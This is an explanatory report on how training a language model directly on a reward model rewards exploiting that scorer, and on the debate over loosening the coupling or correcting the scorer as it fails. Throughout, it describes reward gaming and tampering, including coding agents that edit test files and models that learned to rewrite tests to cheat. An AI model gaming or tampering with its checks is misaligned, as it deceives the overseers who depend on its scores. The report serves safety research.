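# Training a policy directly on a scoring model: why it rewards exploiting the scorer, and what looser arrangements change

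## What it means to train a policy directly on a scorer

Developers of AI systems often cannot write down what they want as a formula, so they build one model to rate another's outputs, then adjust the second model to raise its ratings. OpenAI trained the first ChatGPT this way, and the method is still a standard step in turning a raw language model into an assistant. It has a built-in weakness because the ratings only approximate what developers want, and training reinforces whatever rates highly, including outputs that rate highly by mistake. Researchers disagree about how to fix this. Some would loosen the connection between the rating and the training, some would keep it tight and correct the rater as its mistakes appear, and some want a rater that is hard to fool before training starts.

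In this report, the *policy* is the model being trained. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a chat model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the reply. The *scorer* is whatever rates the policy's outputs, such as a learned reward model, a language model acting as judge, a lie detector, or a program that checks answers to maths problems. The *true objective* is what the designers want. *Scorer error* is an output's score minus its value under the true objective, with both measured on the same scale.

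### A chat model and its reward model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares two replies to show how much of an assistant's quality lies in manner. A user writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. One reply tells them to practise the slides, sleep and stop overthinking it. The other acknowledges that this sounds stressful, suggests a single run-through and then tells them to rest. Nobody has a formula for the better reply, but people can read both and pick one.

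OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project used such picks in a training method that later work built on. OpenAI first trained a language model to answer questions, using about 10,000 examples written mostly by people. It then used human comparisons of replies to about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which is usually a copy of the same language model modified to output a single number. Finally, it trained the chat model to raise that number for its replies to 31,000 prompts.

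The reward model rests on a simple assumption about choice, the Bradley-Terry model. If replies A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If two replies have equal scores, the model predicts a 50 per cent chance that a labeller prefers either one, and a lead of one point raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labellers' choices. Only the gaps between scores matter, because adding ten points to every reply's score leaves the predictions unchanged. The "common scale" in the definition of scorer error is therefore an idealisation, which is useful for reasoning but doesn't exist in a real reward model. A more practical limit is that the reward model is trained on a finite set of comparisons between replies that some earlier model wrote,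 so it extrapolates when it scores replies unlike those.

### One turn of the loop

Training repeats a short cycle. The algorithm samples several replies to a prompt from the current policy, collects a score for each, and changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The updated policy then generates the replies for the next cycle.

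Methods that work like this go by the name of policy gradients. Each sampled reply has an *advantage*, meaning how far its score lies above or below some baseline, and the update moves the parameters in the direction

average over sampled replies of (advantage × gradient of the log-probability of the reply).

The algorithm needs only the scorer's numerical output, so the scorer can be a neural network, a human clicking a button, or a test suite.

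*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a widely used version called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Older methods trained an extra network to predict the baseline. GRPO instead samples a group of replies to the same prompt and uses their mean score as the baseline. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) defines a reply's advantage as its score minus this mean, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

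An invented example shows how a scoring error affects training. The policy writes four replies to the panicking user, and the scorer gives them 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67, and the fourth reply becomes much more probable. Suppose the fourth reply is worth only 0.3 under the true objective, because it offers warm sympathy but no advice. A correct score of 0.3 would have given it an advantage of about −0.3, making it slightly less probable. The scorer's error instead gave it the largest positive advantage in the group. The calculation could not have caught the error because it doesn't include the true value.

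If the scorer overrates all four replies by the same amount, the mean rises by that amount too and the advantages do not change. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that when all the samples in a group solve the problem, or none do, every advantage is zero and the scores contribute nothing to the update. Scoring errors therefore affect training only when they differ between replies to the same prompt, but dividing by the standard deviation can magnify those differences. Scores of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 give the last reply an advantage of 1.73, slightly more than in the example above, although a gap of 0.01 from a learned scorer may well be noise. Lambert describes this bias towards groups with little variation, and a variant called Dr. GRPO that avoids it by leaving out the division.

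GRPO has one built-in limit on how much it changes the policy, called clipping. Once an update has raised or lowered the probability of a sampled output by more than a set fraction, moving it further in the same direction doesn't improve the training objective. Clipping limits the size of each step but not the total change over training, because the next batch is sampled from the updated policy and the limit is then measured from that policy.

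The scorer can be a rule-based verifier instead of a reward model. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), for example, uses one to score each attempt when training models to use tools on maths problems. Rule-based verifiers can also err. One that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a correct result reached through bad reasoning.

### The KL penalty

The policy starts this stage as a capable model, and the usual safeguard is a charge for moving away from that starting point. Training then maximises

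score − β × KL(policy, starting model).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of outputs has moved from where it started. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio of a reply's current probability to its original probability, averaged over the replies the trained policy now writes. If each of those replies is about 2.7 times as probable as it was at the start, the policy has moved one nat, the unit of this measure. The larger β, the weight on the KL penalty, the closer the policy stays to its original distribution while training raises its score.

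Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the outputs on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring replies. They also give the exact solution to the penalised problem, which follows from standard results: the best policy gives each reply its original probability times exp(score/β), rescaled so the probabilities sum to one.

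By that formula, if the scorer overrates a reply by e, the reply's odds against a correctly scored one grow by an extra factor of exp(e/β). For an error of 0.5, the factor is about 1.65 when β is 1 and about 148 when β is 0.1. The penalty therefore limits how far the reward for an overrated reply shifts the policy, but doesn't remove that reward. Lambert reports that many developers who train reasoning models turn the penalty off entirely, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* is one example.

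### Other ways to use a score, or to do without one

*Best-of-n* is the simplest alternative. The model writes n replies, the scorer rates them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. The model's parameters don't change, but each answer takes more computation because n replies must be generated and scored. Rejection sampling, a related method, also fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring replies. Lambert reports that successful implementations of it use 10 to 30 or more replies per prompt.

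*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) needs no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues took their formula for the best policy given the scores and solved it for the scores. The score of a reply equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its original one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two replies to the same prompt, so the prompt term cancels. The policy can then be trained directly on a file of comparisons. Training raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, with larger steps where the policy's implied scores rank the pair wrongly.

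During DPO training, the policy generates no outputs. It learns *off-policy*, from outputs of a fixed or outside source, whereas GRPO learns *on-policy*, from outputs the policy has just produced. A scorer can still influence DPO through the preference labels. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a lie detector only when labellers chose between two replies, then trained some models on the results with DPO and others with GRPO. The labels carry the detector's mistakes into training in both cases, but under DPO the policy cannot discover new ones by trial and error.

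Findings differ on whether DPO performs worse than reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues found it at least as good on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Cundy and Gleave cite later and broader comparisons that show a consistent advantage for on-policy methods. The line between DPO and on-policy methods is also not sharp, because developers can refresh the file of preference pairs with new responses from the model. The recipe for Tülu 3, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, included about a million on-policy preference pairs.

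*Imitation*, which practitioners call supervised fine-tuning, needs no score. Developers show the model good replies and raise the probability of each successive word, as in the original training on web text. But a system that copies demonstrations ends up only at roughly the level of the people who gave them, according to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research non-profit FAR.AI. If a scorer picked the demonstrations, as in rejection sampling, the model is still trained on the score indirectly.

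### Four features of direct coupling

*Direct coupling* is an arrangement in which the score of the policy's own fresh outputs sets its next update, many times over. Four things make a coupling more or less direct, and developers can weaken any of them, which is what *loosening* means here:

- how hard, and for how long, training pushes on the same score;
- whether the score applies to outputs that the policy has just produced;
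- whether the policy's actions can affect the scorer;
- whether the score enters training at all.

| Arrangement | Pressure on one score | Fresh outputs of the policy? | Can its actions affect the scorer? | Does the score enter training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a reward model | High; many updates, with β as a brake | Yes | Depends on what the policy can reach | Yes, at every update |
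| Best-of-n | Limited; grows with n | Yes, from an unchanged model | Depends on what the model can reach | No; it only selects the answer |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | Moderate; set by β and the number of passes over the data | No | No; the labels exist before training | Only through the labels |
| Imitation | None | No | There is no scorer | No |
| Final audit | None during training | Yes, from the finished policy | Depends on what the policy can reach | No, unless developers retrain on the result |

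Best-of-n never uses scores to update the parameters, but it still favours replies that the scorer overrates, because it keeps the highest-scoring of n replies and a reply can score highest because of a scoring error. Keeping a score out of training therefore removes one source of pressure but can leave another. Similarly, the FAR.AI essay points out that pressure returns when developers use an audit to decide whether to abort a run or change its settings.

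The entries in the column on the policy's actions depend far more on the policy's environment than on the algorithm. In the standard chat setup, the policy receives a prompt and writes a reply, and then the episode ends. The reply does not determine the next prompt. A coding agent, by contrast, may be trained with the same update rule but can run commands on the machine where its tests are stored.

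### Incentives, and two kinds of exploit

An *exploit* is an output or action that scores high because the scorer is wrong about it, or because something has interfered with the scorer. A policy has an *incentive* to exploit its scorer if training pushes it in that direction, which doesn't imply that the policy has any wish or plan to do so. In the numerical example above, subtraction and division alone made the sympathetic, useless reply more probable. The FAR.AI essay likewise notes that the "adversary" in such cases may be just a fairly stupid optimisation process. It rates alignment proposals separately for the incentive to exploit a scorer and the ability to do so.

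*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives a stricter version, for what it calls an instrumental goal. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the reward it observes. Both conditions concern cause and effect in the world, not the agent's thoughts. The paper draws the causal links as a diagram and looks for a path from the agent's decisions through the event to the reward. Without such a path, the agent has no instrumental goal to cause the event, but finding a path doesn't prove that it has one, because a link in the diagram may turn out to have no effect.

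An incentive in this sense also differs from what a given training run will produce. A policy gradient can only reinforce what the policy has sampled, so an exploit that never appears in the samples isn't reinforced, however high it would score. But an exploit that appears even once in ten thousand replies may be common a few hundred updates later.

Exploits come in two kinds, which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) calls reward gaming and reward tampering. In reward gaming, the scorer works as built but misjudges the output. In the paper's Atari example, researchers froze a trained reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The reward model's rating of the agent climbed while the agent's actual game score collapsed. Reward tampering means influencing the process that produces the score. According to the paper, a policy could tamper with the human feedback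 behind the reward model, the observations the model receives, the code that runs it, or the memory that holds the result. Everitt and colleagues sort these into tampering with the reward function itself and tampering with the information that reaches it.

If a coding agent is scored on how many tests its program passes, a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers is gaming, since the tests run properly but give the wrong verdict. An agent that edits the test file so that every test passes is tampering. Better tests help against the program that memorises answers, but they do nothing against an agent that can rewrite them, so developers have to protect the file. The paper described the examples of tampering known in 2018 as somewhat contrived. The best of them was a bug in *Super Mario World* that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, but agents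 that work with real files and shells can tamper without such a bug.

Gaming the scorer can be hard to distinguish from tampering with its inputs. The FAR.AI essay describes a training process that learned to appear to grasp an object without grasping it, which fooled the human judges. This could be called gaming, because the judges misread what they saw, or tampering, because the behaviour controlled what they could see. Which label fits depends on whether a sharper judge with the same view would have noticed.

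## The case that direct optimisation makes exploitation part of the goal

Adam Gleave of FAR.AI uses the robot that only seemed to grasp its object as one example in a longer argument, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (March 2023). He observes that most plans for making an advanced AI system safe use other AI systems to train or check it. His best guess is that a moderately resourced attacker can exploit any current machine-learning system that does a non-trivial job, which would include learned scorers. Training a policy on a score acts as such an attacker, because it searches for high-scoring outputs, including those the scorer overrates. Exploiting the scorer is therefore "part of the training objective", which Gleave thinks explains why such exploitation, usually called reward hacking, is so common.

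Gleave's evidence that systems are exploitable by default comes mostly from image classifiers and Go programs. For language, he mentions reward models that gave high scores to gibberish even though developers had retrained them along the way. Later measurements show how much scorers differ. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested seven language models that judge answers to maths problems against a reference answer, using 14 worthless replies such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". One judge accepted the brace as correct on 63 per cent of 471 problems. Another, xVerify, accepted each reply on at most 0.4 per cent. Gleave would presumably expect xVerify to fail on untried strings, and testing it on known tricks can't settle whether it would.

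Scorers can also be expected to have blind spots because they reduce truthfulness, tone, safety and much else to one number, so very different outputs can get the same score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument that a flawed scorer rates equally. Training on that score does not favour the proof, even though the fabricated argument takes less work to produce.

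### Ability and incentive

For Gleave, the danger of a flawed scorer depends on how able the policy is to exploit it and how strong its incentive is to do so. Ability depends partly on computation, which might be a single pass through the policy's own network or a large cluster. It also depends on whether the policy has only a rough idea of how developers test models, can query the scorer, or can read the scorer's weights and source code. Gleave puts little trust in secrecy as a defence, because human researchers have often broken systems they could not inspect or query.

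The incentive to exploit the scorer is strongest when the score drives training. Gleave allows that a policy could also have reason to fool a scorer that never trained it, if the policy has long-term objectives and knows it will face checks. His table combines these two sources of incentive for five approaches.

| Approach | Ability to exploit the scorer | Incentive to exploit it | Risk of exploitation |
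|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Gleave calls these ratings subjective and gives no formula for calculating the last column from the middle ones. They are best read as one researcher's ranking from 2023.

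Scalable oversight, in the second row, gives human judges AI help with work that they can't assess alone, for example by having two models argue against each other. Its rating is lower than one might expect for a better judge because the policy still trains on the verdict. The AI help protects against outputs that would trick the human alone, but not against outputs that fool both the human and the helper.

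The argument also applies to adversarial training, where the scorer is a system that generates attacks and the other system learns to withstand them. Gleave cites networks that seemed robust because they had learned to defeat the usual attack methods this way, but still failed on attacks carried over from a different model.

### Why the update cannot separate value from error

The mechanism takes a few lines of algebra. Write the score of a reply y as

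S(y) = V(y) + e(y),

where V is its value under the true objective and e is the scorer error. The policy's mean score is then its mean true value plus its mean scorer error, and the gradient splits in the same way:

gradient of mean score = gradient of mean true value + gradient of mean scorer error.

Developers want the first term on the right. Training follows the sum, because the algorithm receives S and never sees V or e. In the policy-gradient update, each sampled reply contributes

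[(V − mean V) + (e − mean e)] × gradient of the log-probability of the reply.

Training reinforces a reply just as strongly when scorer error puts it one point above average as when true value does. Changing the learning rate or batch size scales both effects equally. To favour value over error, training needs information that the score does not contain, such as a fresh human label or a second scorer that makes different mistakes.

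Papers define the error with different signs. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also subtracts the true value from the score, whereas Wang and colleagues subtract the score from the true value, so an overrated output has a negative error in their notation.

The error term does not always work against the value term. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed a simplified policy with one prompt, a finite list of outputs and exact gradients. In the simplest version, training raises an output's logit (the number that the policy converts into a probability) at a rate equal to

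probability of the output × (its score − the mean score).

If the scorer overrates a bad output but still places it below the policy's current average, the output loses probability anyway and the mistake does little harm. Underrating can even help, because when a mediocre answer starts out more common than the best one, the policy can drift towards the mediocre answer and stay near it for an arbitrarily long time. A scorer that wrongly marks that answer down speeds up progress. The number of mistakes a scorer makes is therefore a poor guide to the damage they will do. Gleave's argument concerns the mistakes that lift a poor output above the policy's current average.

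None of this requires any intent on the policy's part.

### A model with three answers

Suppose a model can give three kinds of answer. Ordinary answers make up 90 per cent of its output and have a true value of 1. Good answers make up 9.9 per cent and have a true value of 2. The scorer rates both correctly. The remaining 0.1 per cent are exploits, which have a true value of 0 but a score of 4.

The exact solution of the KL-penalised problem reweights each answer by exp(h × score), where h = 1/β. A larger h means harder optimisation.

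| h | Ordinary | Good | Exploits | Mean score | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 75.7% | 22.6% | 1.7% | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| 1.5 | 62.8% | 30.9% | 6.3% | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 44.2% | 35.9% | 19.8% | 1.95 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 8.2% | 18.1% | 73.7% | 3.39 | 0.44 |

At first, optimisation raises true value. By h = 1 the share of good answers has more than doubled, which adds more value than the few extra exploits remove. True value peaks near h = 1.5 and drops below its starting level a little past h = 2.1, while the score keeps rising. A developer who watched only the score would see it improve fastest while true value was falling.

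As h grows, the mean score changes at a rate equal to the variance of the score, so it never falls. The mean true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance between score and true value, so it can rise or fall. In the starting model the two have a correlation of 0.92, so the scorer would look excellent when tested on ordinary output. At h = 3 the correlation is −0.86, because the policy now writes mostly answers that the scorer gets wrong, although the scorer itself has not changed.

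Making exploits rarer in the starting model raises the h at which they overtake good answers, but only a starting probability of exactly zero would prevent it. In the table, they overtake at about h = 2.3. If the starting model produced them a thousand times less often, once in a million answers, they would still overtake at about h = 5.8.

Training the model to imitate its own starting output would leave exploits at 0.1 per cent and true value at 1.10. It would also miss the gain available at h = 1.5.

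The difference between two real models is in the predicted direction. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, cites results from a benchmark of exploits in tool use. The exploit rate was 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 per cent for R1-Zero, a related model that DeepSeek tuned with reinforcement learning. The survey treats this as suggestive, which seems right for one pair of models under one protocol.

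### Isolating scorers and using several

According to Gleave, developers can respond by making scorers harder to exploit or by designing training that tolerates exploitable ones. He prefers the second approach because fewer people work on it. The equivalents in computer security are fixing the holes in a program and limiting what the program is allowed to access, so that a hole does less damage. Developers can do both, but some core component still has to be trustworthy, and limiting access keeps that component small.

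The most direct step is to isolate any scorer that training doesn't need, such as a tool for testing the finished model. The policy should not be able to query it, and its results should stay out of training. The drawback is that when a detector finds a fault, developers can't use its results to train the fault away.

Developers can also use several scorers of different kinds, such as one that attacks the policy with difficult inputs and one that examines its internal workings. If at least one catches an exploit, developers get a warning. This depends on the scorers failing in different cases. Suppose three scorers each pass a given kind of exploit 10 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, all three pass it once in a thousand attempts, but if they share the same blind spot, the figure stays at 10 per cent. Gleave advises against simply trusting the combined verdict, because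 attacks built against one model often work on another, and a policy could blend several attacks into one output.

When training needs a scorer, isolation offers only limited protection, and Gleave advises against creating the pressure to exploit the scorer. He mainly suggests imitation, but also suggests periodically resetting the policy to an earlier checkpoint and retraining it on the current scorer.

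### What imitation costs, and how it can fail

Imitation uses no score, so no scorer error enters the update. The closest thing to an exploit is overfitting, where the model copies accidents of the dataset, which Gleave considers fairly harmless. He still lists some risk in the table, because a model might develop its own objectives during training, and those could give it reason to hide from inspection tools.

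The drawback of imitation is a ceiling at roughly the demonstrator's level. Gleave allows for modest gains above it, because a model can average out its demonstrators' mistakes and may generalise slightly beyond them. In the three-answer model, developers who trained only on good answers could raise true value to 2, higher than in any row of the table, but they could not reach 3 if nobody knew how to write an answer worth 3. One compromise is to start with a policy trained by imitation and add a limited amount of optimisation, as with a KL penalty or best-of-n.

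That compromise has a weakness, because demonstrations can contain exploits. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this with an arithmetic game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both its solution file and the file that tests it, so it can earn full reward by changing the target or by rewriting the test to pass everything. A hidden check records whether the arithmetic is correct.

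The team first trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned the models that had not cheated on about 15,600 solutions by o4-mini, an OpenAI model, all of which had passed the visible test. About 1.2 per cent of these solutions were cheats. After imitation alone, the models still cheated at a rate near zero. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80 to 90 per cent, while Llama3.1-8B's stayed near zero.

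Imitation alone had the effect Gleave expected, but the steps before and after it caused problems. The team had used the scorer to select the demonstrations, keeping whatever passed the test, as is common practice, so they included cheats. The later training stage then amplified the cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated almost exclusively by rewriting the test, whereas Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat without demonstrations, changed the target number. The demonstrations seem to have taught a particular exploit as well as a tendency to cheat.

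### Iterated distillation and amplification

If imitation can't exceed its demonstrator, developers could try to build a better demonstrator. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed doing this by combining answers to easier questions into answers to harder ones, with no external reward function. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of Christiano's scheme, likens it to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. The imitative version that Gleave rates works as follows:

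1. Developers train a model to imitate how a person answers questions. It is weak, and they presume it is safe.
2. They amplify it. The model receives a harder question, puts smaller questions to copies of itself, and combines their answers. This is slow, but the group can do more than one copy can.
3. They distil the result by training a new model to imitate the group's answers directly. Nguyen (2020), in *My understanding of Paul Christiano's iterated amplification AI safety research agenda*, describes the new model as faster and slightly weaker than the group.
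4. They return to step 2 with the new model.

To judge whether a long contract is fair to a tenant, the model in step 2 might assign one copy to work out what each clause requires, another to work out what local law allows, and a third to check whether the two conflict.

In the scheme Gleave describes, a model asks smaller questions and copies of it answer them, so the copies take the scorer's role. Reinforcement learning on a score favours inputs that make the scorer fail, if the failure raises the score. Here, the model asking the questions needs correct answers to give a correct answer itself, so it has an incentive to avoid questions on which its copies are likely to fail. Gleave concludes that the scheme steers optimisation away from exploits, and rates the incentive to exploit as low.

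He rates the ability as high, because a model is well placed to find its own weak points. He adds that recognising an exploit may be easier than creating one, and if so, the same knowledge would help with defence. He worries that one bad answer could "infect" the rest, because a copy that receives a misleading answer may build its own answer on it and pass the result upwards. As a rough illustration, suppose each small answer independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of being bad in a way that spreads. A question that needs a thousand small answers would then go wrong 63 per cent of the time. The real figure depends on how often the model that combines the answers detects something odd, and nobody knows that in advance. Distillation would then train the next model on the resulting answers, including any bad ones that went undetected.

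The benefit also depends on training the new model to imitate the amplified group's answers. Training it to raise a score given by the group would restore the direct coupling to a scorer that the scheme avoids. Even the imitative version takes more compute than ordinary imitation, since every training answer requires many calls to the model, and it only suits tasks that break into parts. The experiments that Christiano and colleagues offered as support in 2018 used algorithmic problems. In OpenAI's post on the method, Christiano and Amodei described their exploration of it as preliminary.

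### How quickly exploits take hold

Gleave's argument gives the direction in which training pushes a policy, but not whether exploitation will take ten training steps or ten million. The three-answer table may make the exploit look more urgent than it is, because it shows where penalised training ends up but not how long it takes to get there. In the simplified setting that Shang and colleagues studied, the push on each output is multiplied by that output's probability. For the three answers, their formula gives good answers about 31 times the initial push that exploits get, even though the exploits score twice as high.

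Shang and colleagues also prove a more general result for their simplified policies. If the scorer errs only on outputs that are rare enough at the start, the policy stays close to the one the true objective would have produced for a given length of training. But the threshold for "rare enough" shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so the guarantee is much more useful for short runs than for long ones.

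Lyu and colleagues tested the role of rarity. Among 174,760 replies from their starting model, only 19 fell into any of the 14 worthless kinds. When they trained the model against the most vulnerable judge without adding any exploits, no exploit took hold in three runs of 300 steps. To study exploitation, they first had to fine-tune the model to produce the worthless strings.

They tried to predict which string each run would exploit first. Their predictor, *exposure*, multiplies the rate at which the starting model produces a string by the rate at which the judge accepts it. Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 33 main runs with planted strings, and in all 12 the policy first exploited the string with the highest exposure. The string that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6. In further runs that rejected one string by rule, as a patch would, another string took over, and exposure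 predicted which one in three of four cases.

Their result qualifies the first step of Gleave's argument. Exploitation depends not only on the size of a flaw in the scorer but also on whether the policy comes across it. Overall accuracy was an even worse predictor. On hard problems, a judge with an accuracy of 0.979 was exploited with all three random seeds, while the model it was built from, with an accuracy of 0.933, was exploited with only one. The more accurate judge also accepted the worthless strings more often.

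Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where most honest attempts fail, so an accepted exploit scores far above its group's mean. Lyu and colleagues estimate that its advantage is about 2.6 times what it would be on an easy problem. These results come from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, trained in short runs on maths problems with whole-number answers. A larger model might sample exploits that nobody planted, as two models did in *Countdown-Code* when they learned to cheat unaided.

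The training recipe also affects how soon cheating becomes common. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 reinforcement-learning runs on programming problems whose tests the model could cheat, and recorded the step at which at least half of the sampled answers were cheats. A model that cheated more often at the start did not necessarily reach that point sooner. Sampling more answers per problem made it come sooner, presumably because training then found rare cheats earlier. Putting easy problems first had the same effect, perhaps because the hard ones then arrived together, with few correct answers to compete with the cheats.

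This need not conflict with exposure, which depends on the starting rate, because Lyu and colleagues compared strings within a run and kept the training recipe fixed, whereas Deng and colleagues compared different starting models and recipes. Deng and colleagues also found that changing the problem order could delay exploitation. They fitted a simulator to a few reference runs and used it to pick four orderings, which on average reached the halfway point 96.6 per cent later than four ordinary ones. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the time before the policy exploited a scorer's bias also varied substantially from one bias to another.

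### From exploitation to harm

An exploit can dominate a policy and still do little damage. Under one formal definition, a scorer is hackable if it ranks some policy above another that is better under the true objective. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that this does not establish whether the policy that training produces will be beneficial or harmful, let alone catastrophic. The three-answer scorer is hackable by that definition, yet training on it at h = 1 produces a better policy than the initial one.

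Gleave makes a similar concession with the example of a self-driving car. Its reward model gives +1 for reaching the destination, −10 for a crash, and by mistake +3 for circling the block whenever the car sees a certain arrangement of stickers on road signs. The mistake wastes the passenger's time, but the car still gains nothing by crashing. A scorer may be good enough if it judges disasters correctly, even if it makes minor errors, and this is easier to achieve than a scorer with no exploits.

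He is mainly concerned with a different case, in which a highly capable policy comes out of training with the wrong aims because it exploited the scorer meant to align it. The experiments with small models cannot show how likely that is, but they do show a more ordinary harm. In *Countdown-Code*, some models stopped producing correct solutions as they learned to cheat, so training on the flawed test left them worse at the arithmetic than before.

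## The case for keeping the loop tight and correcting the scorer as it fails

Gleave's argument is strongest when the scorer stays fixed while training searches it for mistakes, but developers can keep repairing the scorer. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a commenter whom Gleave calls Ryan argued that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback already includes such repairs, and so doesn't need a robust scorer.

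On Ryan's account, the scorer only has to be right about the outputs that the current policy produces. If the policy finds an exploit, human raters see it in the replies they compare and mark it down. Developers retrain the scorer on these comparisons, and the exploit no longer scores well. The policy may then find another exploit, which raters catch in the same way. Ryan claims that each batch of human labels lets developers optimise a bit further before the scorer goes wrong, not that the scorer will ever withstand arbitrary attacks. On this view, a weak scorer lowers *sample efficiency*, the improvement developers get per label, so they need more labels, but it doesn't make training less safe.

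Developers were correcting scorers like this well before the exchange. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the method, cites examples from 2020 and 2022. In these, people labelled the improved policy's replies, which were better than most of the replies the reward model had learned from. The review calls the procedure effective but expensive and slow.

### What one correction buys

The three-answer model supports Ryan's argument. Exploits make up 0.1 per cent of the starting model's replies, so raters who read 1,000 replies would expect to see one exploit. At h = 1.5, where true value peaks, they would expect to see 63. Optimisation therefore makes the exploit common enough to catch easily at about the point where it starts to do harm.

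Suppose the raters catch the first exploit and the corrected scorer gives it 0. Suppose also that a second exploit has a score of 4 and a true value of 0, and starts at one reply in a million. At h = 1.5 it makes up about 6 replies in 100,000, so the raters have probably missed it. With the first exploit corrected, true value keeps rising until about h = 4.1 and peaks at 1.81, compared with 1.25 before the correction. By then the second exploit makes up about 3 per cent of replies, so the next batch of labels will almost certainly include it.

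This example assumes that one correction removes a whole kind of exploit and that raters recognise exploits, but both assumptions may be false for real scorers and raters.

### How many labels correction needs

Gleave agreed that enough rounds of correction would probably produce an accurate scorer, but he was unsure how many rounds that would take. The number of labels needed might grow linearly with the difficulty of the problem if the scorer generalises correctly from each correction, or exponentially if people have to correct most exploits one by one.

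Suppose a policy can build exploits from any combination of 20 stylistic tricks. A scorer that learns to ignore each trick separately needs about 20 lessons, while one that learns only about the exact combinations it has seen needs more than a million. In the second case, Gleave pointed out, developers might as well drop the scorer and have people rate the policy's outputs directly. He was also wary of calling something "just" a matter of sample efficiency, since even decision trees, a very simple learning method, could in a sense lead to general AI with unlimited data and computation.

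His evidence for the pessimistic case was that deliberate adversarial training, at practical scales, still leaves models very vulnerable. He saw no reason why the accidental version in human-feedback training would do better. His work on Go gives an example of a correction that didn't last. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a July 2023 post, describes an attacker his team trained to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The first exploit tricked KataGo into passing too early. After the team patched it, the attacker made no progress for so long that they considered cancelling the run. Then it found a different exploit, capturing large circular groups of stones, which neither the team nor KataGo's lead developer had fixed when the post appeared. Go is a harsh test of Ryan's view, though, because the attacker trained only to defeat KataGo, whereas a KL penalty usually restrains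 a chat policy.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* warns that a policy may exploit its scorer faster than people can supply the labels to correct it. In the discussion, Gleave added that collecting labels during training is a nuisance and that developers seem to do as little of it as they can.

Ryan replied that sample efficiency looked fine in practice and improved as models grew. He also put a dilemma to Gleave. If human feedback were as inefficient as Gleave feared, companies should already find that it loses out to cheaper and less safe signals, such as heavy training on automated checks of outcomes. Otherwise, something would have to reverse the trend later. Ryan knew of no reason to expect a reversal, and human feedback was commercially popular. (He also thought that DPO, which has no separate reward model, would remove the problem altogether.)

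Gleave objected that the same reasoning would suggest that nobody needs to worry about AI safety, since InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 and followed instructions better, and GPT-4 was better still. Ryan answered that there is a clear reason to expect the trend to break in the case of an AI takeover, and asked what the equivalent reason was here.

Gleave answered that human feedback currently helps a model select abilities it already has, which takes few labels. Teaching it to do something better than any human would take far more training, and people couldn't supply fresh labels fast enough. Ryan wasn't convinced that such teaching would be necessary, because a model may already have to be smarter than human writers to predict their writing well enough. Feedback would then only need to bring that ability out.

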